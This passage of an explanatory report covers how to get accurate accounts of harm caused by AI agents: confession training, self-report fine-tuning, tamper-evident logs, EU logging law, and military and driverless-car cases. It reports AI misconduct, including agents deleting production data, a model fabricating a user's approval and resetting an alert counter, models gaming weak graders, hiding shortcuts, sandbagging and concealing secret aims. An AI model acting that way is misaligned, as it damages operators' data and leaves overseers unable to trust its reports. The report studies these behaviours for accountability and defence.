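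This is confabulation without a motive to deceive. The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" may be similar. People often say this after a serious mistake, so a model trained on their writing would learn to say it too.

Models can also leave out a reason that did influence them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The method is strong because the researchers knew what had changed the answer without relying on the model's explanation.

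Those models are old now, but Anthropic found related problems in Mythos 5.1. In some flagged transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action even though its internal activity suggested it had already decided. Such reasoning would mislead an investigator about how the model made its decision.

Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been inserted. Its reports were therefore good evidence that a concept had been inserted, but the absence of a report was not good evidence that nothing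 had been. This ability is too unreliable to settle a dispute about intent.

When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the most frequent concern in the model's answers was a similar one, that its self-reports might not be valid because training might have taught it to give positive answers. The concern is reasonable, although training could also have taught it to express doubt.

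### Agents compared with armed forces

Agents have one important advantage over armed forces in reporting harm accurately, because much of the damage they do is to files and databases they can inspect. An agent can usually list the tables that remain, whereas a pilot cannot go into a collapsed building. The small models that Kaya and colleagues tested named the damage in up to four-fifths of damaging runs. The coalition admitted a far smaller share of the civilian deaths that Airwars counted. This comparison makes the agents look better than it should, because their tasks were short and the damage was in the database they had just been editing.

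Investigators can also record an agent's run and repeat it, which they cannot do with an air strike. Apollo found a behaviour that occurred 17 times in ten thousand runs. Repetition can show whether a failure recurs and whether different instructions would have prevented it. But a rerun samples the same model's behaviour without recreating the original event, so an agent that behaves well in the rerun may still have lied in the original. Simulated conditions can also differ from real ones. When OpenAI showed a judge model an original run and a GPT-6 Astra rerun side by side, the judge picked the rerun as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

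Investigators can ask an agent the same question in a hundred different forms and compare the answers. A soldier, by contrast, may forget, refuse to talk or agree on a story with colleagues. But the agent's answers are only as reliable as the information it still has. If the software has condensed its earlier steps, the agent may fill the gaps with guesses.

The absence of a career matters less than it seems, because training can give agents the same habits that ambition gives people. Suppose an agent fails a task during training. It gets a reward of 0 if it admits this and 1 if it claims success and the grader believes it. If the grader catches false claims with probability p and gives them a penalty of s, then claiming success earns on average:

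(1 − p) − p × s

With no penalty, false claims earn more reward than admissions of failure unless the grader catches every false claim. With a penalty of 4, admissions earn more once the grader catches more than 20% of false claims. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's rule for people who report their own offences, but the agent does not need to calculate anything, because training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more reward.

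Developers sometimes reward the wrong behavior by accident. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic discovered that some tasks involving a computer's screen rewarded the model for guessing login details. It then audited all tasks of this type, found that about half either encouraged cheating or left easy ways to cheat, and removed those from future training until it could improve them. The problem was with the model's actions rather than its reports, but a grader that cannot distinguish a legitimate solution from cheating also cannot check whether the agent describes its solution accurately.

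Copies of one model also share blind spots. Two officers who review the same strike video may disagree because they have different experience. If one copy of a model doesn't think of a lost backup as harm, thousands of other copies probably won't either, so asking one to check another adds little. There may also be some favouritism. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, attributing them sometimes to Claude and sometimes to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. Shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem, because a lenient grader still sees the fault. These blind spots may also affect the measurements above, since a Claude model scored Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated sessions.

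Agents also seldom see the later effects of their actions. Most stop working when the task ends, but nobody may notice a deleted backup until they need it, and a faulty payment rule may overcharge customers for months. The military at least has permanent staff who can receive a complaint from Mosul years after a strike. A customer's complaint about an agent's work goes to the operator, and the agent will never learn that its report was wrong unless someone passes the complaint on.

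## Training agents to admit what they did

Training can accidentally reward false reports, so developers have begun trying to reward true ones. OpenAI has a model follow its main answer with a second output, called a confession, and rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a first trial on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models.

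### From answer to confession

The model first answers the user as usual. The surrounding software then sends it a message asking for a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It gives a verdict on each one, with reasons, and then lists any sources of uncertainty, such as an ambiguous instruction or a difficult judgement call.

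In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it said it had described the sport as asked but had not met the word counts, noting that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

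During training, another model scores the confession on whether its list of goals is complete, whether its verdicts are accurate, and whether the model being trained mentioned its uncertainties. The main answer earns a separate reward, which nothing in the confession can reduce. Barak, Wu and two other OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect the reward, and keep whatever it gained from the offence.

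The judge has no record of which answers broke the rules. If developers had one, they could penalise those answers directly and would have less need for confessions.

### Why honesty can pay

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect training to favour honest confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so training favours the trick. The model must then report whether it used one, and it gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its report. If a false denial also fools the judge half the time, denying the trick gets an average reward of 0.5. Admitting it gets more as long as the judge can verify a true admission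 more than half the time.

Barak and colleagues think judges can usually check a model's admission. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the line of code where it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

This argument depends on keeping the rewards separate. Suppose the trick has already worked, giving the model a reward of 1 for its answer, and the judge verifies 90% of true admissions. The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with one in which admitting the trick cancels the answer's reward.

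| What the model does after a successful trick | Separate rewards | Admission cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Denies it | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the right-hand column, the model gets a higher reward for denying than for admitting. This would be true even if the judge detected every denial, because the model would keep the reward of 1 for its answer. Separate rewards remove the penalty for reporting. Kaplow and Shavell's condition requires that penalty to be small compared with the expected penalty for silence.

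Rewarding the report separately from the task does not discourage the trick itself. Using the trick and confessing earns an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while an honest attempt with an equally convincing report earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

The argument is also weaker for damage that is hard to see. If a judge accepts 95% of false denials because it cannot detect the damage, an agent earns more reward by admitting the damage only if the judge accepts more than 95% of true admissions. A judge that accepted every admission without checking would also reward false ones, making admissions less reliable as evidence.

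### A judge that could not count

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge. All the tasks set word counts for sentences, and the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The judge was bad at counting, so the model being trained learned tricks such as the false labels in the chef's letter. As training went on, the judge caught fewer violations of the word counts, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly 100% of its failures.

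This is good evidence that a judge can reward a model for accurately admitting a fault the judge would otherwise have missed. It is weaker evidence about how models would report other kinds of harm, because a wrong word count is easy to describe and the model can find it by recounting. OpenAI had also not repeated the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

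In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

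### What confessions miss

Almost all the failures that confessions missed in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess accurately when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

That is reassuring for anyone worried about scheming AI, but it helps less with accountability. A company that loses its database needs the report just as much when its agent made an honest mistake as when it knowingly broke a rule. Hospital staff failed to report catheter infections for a similar reason.

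A confession also covers only what the model identifies as worth listing. An agent told to delete all but five tables, as in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, might list "remove everything else" as a goal, mark it as achieved, and never mention the lost backup. The judge scores the list for completeness, but it would have to identify that omission on its own. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they did not know to ask.

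They also compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A separate judge recorded whether each confession gave the misbehaviour that the test was meant to provoke as the reason an objective failed, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out, or denied it. When the model really had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason for a failure, where it had previously said it was unsure. But GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training and rarely lied in its confessions, so these tests give little idea of whether the method would work on a model that often lied in them.

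On one test, fewer of the model's confessions met the judge's standard after training. The test gave the model a reason to underperform by stating that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The researchers read the apparent misses and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. An investigator who read such a confession would learn what the model did, but could easily take the wrong answers for ordinary mistakes.

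A developer can also look for misconduct in the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues gave an AI monitor the reasoning, the confession, or both. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many tests the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, perhaps because some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether it had done anything wrong.

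Confessions worked even when the model answered without written reasoning, an advantage that may become more important. In September, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. Developers would have less to read if models did more of their reasoning that way.

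OpenAI's published experiments used little data and computing power. As of January 2026, Barak and colleagues planned to add confessions to all of the company's ordinary training environments, which is possible because the judge doesn't need an answer key.

### Practising on small mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a less resource-intensive approach called self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The 770 conversations contained nothing about secret aims.

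The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim and told it to keep that aim strictly confidential. In one task, the model organised a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it tutored the user while trying to get their email address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 denied having a secret aim. With it, the model nearly always admitted a secret aim when it had one, and falsely admitted one in no more than 1% of the runs where it had none. It scored 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of secret aims that the questioning uncovers with the share of admissions that are true. That implies the model reported about 96% or 97% of its secret aims, a rate high enough that the lack of an admission is also evidence that it has none.

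The model disclosed less about what the aim was. Li and colleagues divided each aim into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning did not change how much it revealed.

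The model's answers depended on how the researchers questioned it. It was more willing to admit a hidden objective than to agree that it had done something harmful, partly because some of the aims, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open question about its secret objective. An investigator may therefore learn more by asking an agent what it was trying to do before asking whether it caused harm.

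Two variations on the training help to explain why it worked. In the first, the model practised admitting false answers that the researchers had written into the conversation, without learning to produce them itself, and most of the benefit disappeared. The second used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call its wrong answers false, which was accurate, but much of it returned when they instead trained the model to call those answers true, which matched its beliefs although it was inaccurate.

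The training seems to have taught the model to report what it believed, whether or not the belief was correct, so it does not help with damage that an agent never noticed. In these tests, the model always had the information it needed, because the secret aim was in its instructions. Li and colleagues warn that an aim learned in training might be harder to draw out, and that the model might be unable to put it into words.

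GPT-4.1 may also have confessed partly because it had become less obedient to system instructions, which included the order to keep the aim confidential. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's instruction, the model followed the system instruction 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

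After the training, the model pursued its secret aims about as successfully as before and evaded an AI monitor about as often.

An operator could leave its agent unchanged and use a trained copy only for questioning. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the trained model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The trained model detected secret aims slightly less well, recovered noticeably fewer details, and failed to resist the cover story on some tasks where it had resisted before.

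Both methods apply only after the work is over. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to raise a flag while misbehaving. The flags caught cases that outside monitoring missed, and using both worked best.

### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of research Anthropic published in November 2025, compares ways to get honest answers from dishonest models and to detect their lies. The research covered five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. General honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, while training models specifically to report their own deception raised it to 52%.

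Anthropic also tried giving models a section of their output reserved for honest statements, similar to a confession. This worked no better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the section, so a separate channel may matter less than OpenAI's argument suggests. But OpenAI trained its model to confess through reinforcement learning, which might make a separate channel work better, and nobody has settled the question.

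Models that had lied could often identify the lie when asked separately. Given one lie and one honest statement, they ranked the lie as more suspicious 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the MASK results, this is a reason to question an agent again, although the models still got roughly one comparison in seven wrong.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute raise a problem with experiments of this kind. They found that models trained to lie often did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. If that was true of some of Anthropic's test models, part of the rise from 27% to 65% may reflect corrected beliefs rather than greater honesty.

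### When training punishes disclosure

Google accidentally tested the opposite incentive in a small training run, separate from any production model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts (ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended), and the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

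If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, a 26% rise would mean 1,260 in the same number of tasks at the end. Silent shortcuts would have grown from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who tracked the problem by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was shrinking quickly when it was growing.

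The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts, which meant losing the reward they earned, or by no longer mentioning them, which let it keep that reward. A shortcut it didn't mention therefore scored better than one it discussed.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though there were only two runs. Written reasoning also differs from a report to an operator, since nobody asked the model to describe what it had done. But the same incentive would apply to a final report or a confession if admitting something there lowered the model's reward.

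Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who collect confessions will be tempted to penalise the failures they reveal, because an admitted failure is an obvious example of what the next model should not do. But penalising answers because the model confessed to faults in them recreates the right-hand column of the table above. Developers can avoid this by fixing the task or the grader that made cheating worthwhile.

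Penalties do not always backfire. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that penalising misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning could improve its conduct when the training pressure was light. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. With one common training method, deception fell substantially only when the detector caught more than 75% of lies. Google, by contrast, penalised shortcuts that the model had been open about.

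### Will admissions hold up outside training?

A model that can tell training from real use might learn to confess only under training conditions. A confession in training carries no penalty for the model, but in real use an admission may lead an operator to shut the agent down or may lose the operator a customer, and the operator may instruct the agent to say as little as possible. Apollo Research found that models increasingly reasoned about feedback and oversight, which it calls metagaming. Apollo does not consider this harmful in itself but notes that a model needs such reasoning to get around safeguards that rely on training.

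Learning to recognise dishonesty in one setting may not carry over to another either. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models trained to detect lies did barely better on unfamiliar kinds of cases than models only given instructions. The models judged statements rather than confessing to anything, so the comparison is indirect.

The best reply is that honesty training has already carried over to unfamiliar tests. OpenAI evaluated confessions on tasks unlike those it had used in training. Li and colleagues trained a model to admit mistakes in a two-turn quiz, and it then revealed secret aims after tasks of 20 to 150 turns, despite orders to keep quiet. Other kinds of safety training have carried over as well. When Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, the best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on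 models up to 4.7 times larger. If OpenAI adds confessions to all its ordinary training, as Barak and colleagues hope, a model will have fewer ways to tell when a judge is going to read them.

This evidence makes it unlikely that agents trained to confess do so only when asked familiar questions. But these were all tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. No confession in them had real consequences for a business that depended on the agent.

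## Keeping records the agent cannot rewrite

Even an agent trained to confess can report only what it noticed and what remains in its working text. The system around the agent writes an action log while the agent works, so the log does not depend on what the agent noticed or retained. When an operator and its suppliers disagree about what an agent did, the log can settle much of the argument if it covers the disputed event and nobody has changed it since.

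### What a log has to hold

The agent's apology was not enough to settle several questions about the PocketOS deletion. The table lists the entries needed to answer them and who should write each entry.

| Entry | Who should write it | Question at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, and everything else the agent read | The software that runs the agent | Did anyone ask for a deletion? |
| Exact model version and settings | The developer's servers | Which model chose the command? |
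| Each tool call, with its input and result | The software that runs the agent, and the service that receives the call | What did the command delete? |
| The key used and its permissions | The service that issued the key | What was this key allowed to do? |
| Human approvals | An approval screen the agent cannot operate | Did anyone see the command first? |
| Times | Synchronised clocks on every system | How long did anyone have to stop it? |
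| Identity of the agent and of whoever started it | The software that runs the agent | For whom was it acting? |

The log has to include what the agent read as well as what it did, because investigators need both to tell a lie from a mistake. If the software condensed earlier steps into a summary, the log must also contain both the original steps and the summary, because the agent may have had only the summary when it wrote its report.

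Anyone who wants to rerun a task needs the exact version of the model, because the company can change the model or its settings without changing the product's name.

The record of an approval should contain the exact command that the person saw. Someone who agreed to "clean up staging" has not agreed to delete a storage volume. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly criticises companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would name the reviewer and state what that person may decide, when they should step in and where they escalate problems. It would also record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

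Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose a lead agent starts three sub-agents and lets them all use its own database key. If a table disappears, the database's log will show only that key, which any of the four agents could have used. Each sub-agent therefore needs a separate key and identifier, and the log has to link each sub-agent's identifier to the agent that started it, and so on up to a person or company. Without the last link, investigators might find the program that deleted the table but not the person or company responsible for it.

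### Claims and records

When an agent runs a program's tests, the testing software returns a result, which the logger can copy without involving the agent. If the agent then writes that all the tests passed, that sentence is a claim, even if it is stored in the same file as the result. The logger should still keep it, because it proves that the agent made the claim and when. The agent's written reasoning is also a claim and should be kept for the same reason.

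An agent can mislead people if it can write entries that they will treat as a record. Claude Fable 5.1 invented a quotation in which a user approved a deletion, and in another case it reset a count of unanswered alerts. Neither would have worked if the approval had come from a button that only the user could press and the alert system had kept the count.

Entries are most reliable when two systems record the same event separately. The software that runs the agent can store the command it sent, and the service at the other end can store the command it received. Railway confirmed that the PocketOS deletion command had arrived with a valid key, so that fact did not depend on the agent's account. If the two records disagree, at least one is wrong or someone has changed it.

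### How a hash chain exposes a change

The company that holds a log may have reasons to edit it. A hash chain lets an outsider detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing the text almost certainly gives a different one.

The logger begins each new entry with the hash of the entry before it, then computes a hash of the whole new entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. At intervals, the logger sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, which stores it with the time it arrived. To check the log, an examiner recomputes every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the result with the copy the outside party holds.

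Real hashes are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. Each entry's letters are added up, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and seven times the previous fingerprint is added to that sum. The last three digits of the total are the new fingerprint. In the example, the agent lists the tables in a database, deletes the orders table and sends a report.

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
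|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List tables | 0 | 119 + 7 × 0 = 119 | 119 |
| 2. Delete orders | 119 | 130 + 7 × 119 = 963 | 963 |
| 3. Send report | 963 | 134 + 7 × 963 = 6,875 | 875 |

The logger files 875 with the outside party. Later, someone changes the second entry to "delete drafts", whose letters add up to 119. The entry's fingerprint is now 119 + 7 × 119 = 952, but the third entry still begins with 963, so the examiner can see that something has changed.

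A careful forger would repair the third entry too. With 952 in place of 963, its fingerprint becomes 134 + 7 × 952 = 6,798, whose last three digits are 798. An examiner who had only the file would now find nothing wrong. But the outside party still holds the original fingerprint, 875. The forger would have to change that copy as well, which is why the company must not control it.

The toy rule is easy to fool. The letters of "delete folders" also add up to 130, so that substitution would leave every fingerprint unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The outside party cannot reconstruct the log from its fingerprint, so the company can submit the fingerprint without revealing its customers' data.

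### What the chain misses

A hash chain protects only the events the logger records. If an agent writes a script that reaches the database by a route the logger doesn't monitor, the chain will be intact but incomplete. Only another record, such as the database's own log, would show the missing event.

A false entry also gets a valid hash. If software had copied Fable 5.1's invented approval into a log, the chain would have preserved it unchanged, and the intact chain might have made it more convincing. The chain would also preserve wrong timestamps from a faulty clock and false entries from an intruder who controls the logging software.

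The interval between deposits matters too. If the logger deposits a hash once an hour, anyone who controls the log has up to an hour to rewrite the latest entries. Before the first deposit, they can delete the whole file and leave no sign that it existed. PocketOS lost its data within nine seconds. Software could close most of this gap by recording a destructive command and depositing the hash before running the command, which would add a short delay.

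Once the outside party has a hash of the log, the company cannot deny that the log existed, but the log's contents cannot be recovered from the hash. The log therefore needs a second copy in a place the agent cannot access with its keys. A log stored on the volume that PocketOS lost would have been lost too.

A dishonest company could also keep two chains, submit hashes for both to the outside party, and later produce the one that suits it. The outside party can prevent this by accepting only one chain for each system.

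### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

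Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. The institute suggests practices such as identifying the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and giving each dataset a unique identifier. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, sub-agents or hash chains, so a log could meet its wording and still be of little use in a dispute like the one at PocketOS.

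Two other articles of the Act cover how long companies must keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, covers the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, which uses the system and corresponds to the operator in this report. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so records held by an outside service may not be covered.

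None of these three articles applies yet. Logging for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, was due to become mandatory on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027. The date for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, is now August 2, 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

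Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since August 2026. Because of the delay, providers do not have to keep the logs that would help explain such incidents until 16 months later. The rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so it is unclear how much the reporting duty can achieve before then.

Even after 2027, the Act would probably not require a log in a case like PocketOS, because maintaining a car-rental database with a coding agent is not one of the listed uses. Most publicly known agent failures involved similarly ordinary uses.

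### Standards, privacy and cost

The 2026 regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Many engineers instead use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its AI conventions include fields for the model, the agent and the tool it called, and each step can carry the identifier of the step that started it. In 2025 the project still described these conventions as in development. By default they left out the content of messages and tool calls, partly because it can be sensitive. An operator who kept that default could learn that an agent had called a deletion tool but not what it had deleted.

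RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how a timestamping service can sign a document's hash together with the time the hash arrived, without seeing the document.

Leaving out content helps protect customers' emails, medical details and passwords, which a full agent log may contain. The PocketOS agent found its key in an unrelated file, and an agent could find keys in a log the same way if the log included them. Logs should therefore contain a key's identifier rather than the key.

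Data protection law may also require a company to erase personal details, which would break a chain that included them directly. The logger can avoid this by keeping the sensitive text in a separate file and putting only a hash in the chain. The hash is computed from the text and a random number together, so that nobody can work out the text by testing likely guesses. If the company later erases the text and the random number, the rest of the chain can still be verified, though investigators can no longer read what the entry contained.

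Storing text costs little. If the log of each task takes two megabytes, the logs of 100,000 tasks fill 200 gigabytes, which costs about four dollars a month at two cents per gigabyte. Video of the agent's screen could take hundreds of times as much space. People's time costs much more. In the earlier example, 99,602 of 100,000 tasks ended without an admission, and spending ten minutes reading each of their logs would take about 16,600 hours.

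datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes the Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. Six months is short for harm that comes to light slowly. A company may not miss a deleted backup until a disk fails the following year, and the Pentagon took more than three years to acknowledge the deaths in Zerai. Keeping everything for years would expose more people's data, but an operator could keep the records of deletions, payments and other irreversible actions for longer than the rest. The EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to retain data and documents, which helps only if it acts before they delete them.

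### The school in Minab

The gravest recent dispute over AI's part in a harm concerns American strikes on Iran, and the AI Act would not have required any log for them. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog explains, and the strikes are outside its jurisdiction anyway.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reported that the school had its own website and that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separated it from the base by 2016.

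American target records still described the site as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources said officials also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

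Press reports disagree about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. That is a weaker claim than Erfan's headline. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, had recommended the school site. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. These accounts may be compatible, since software that drew on the old records could have recommended the site,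 and people who trusted it could have approved the strike without checking newer images.

Claude's role is harder to establish. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was one of them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.

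The companies have not resolved the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). If Anthropic does not know, the military probably holds any useful log.

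The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Senator Jack Reed complained in August that Congress still had no separate account of the strike (*Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly finished for months and would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections. They were still unpublished on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

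A complete log could answer much of what Congress asked by showing whether Maven put the site forward, how old the underlying imagery was, whether anyone consulted Claude about the site, and who approved the strike and after how many minutes. Such records have corrected military accounts before. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing.

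For Minab, though, the log would also contain the entry that wrongly described the school as a naval facility. A hash chain could prove only that nobody had altered that entry since the strike. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not it used AI. She adds that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, so even if a log identified the person who approved the strike, that person might not be criminally liable.

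A log also records what a system did, while the harm often happens elsewhere. PocketOS's log could show the deletion command but not how much business the rental companies lost. A targeting log might show where and when a missile hit but would have no entry for the children in the building. Their deaths are known from outside accounts, which still differ on the death toll. EconoTimes cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths, while Reed's office cites credible reports of at least 175.

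## Checking reports from outside

In an external audit, an independent body checks an organisation's reports and records. An auditor of an AI agent has to be independent of both the developer and the operator. Good records make an audit possible, but they don't ensure that a company reports everything in them. In 2023, for example, a company had video of its driverless taxi seriously injuring a person, but left the worst part out of its reports.

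### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. It braked, but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

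The car's cameras filmed the crash, and Cruise had the video by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to play the video without commenting on the dragging. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, insisted that the footage it saw had ended before the dragging.

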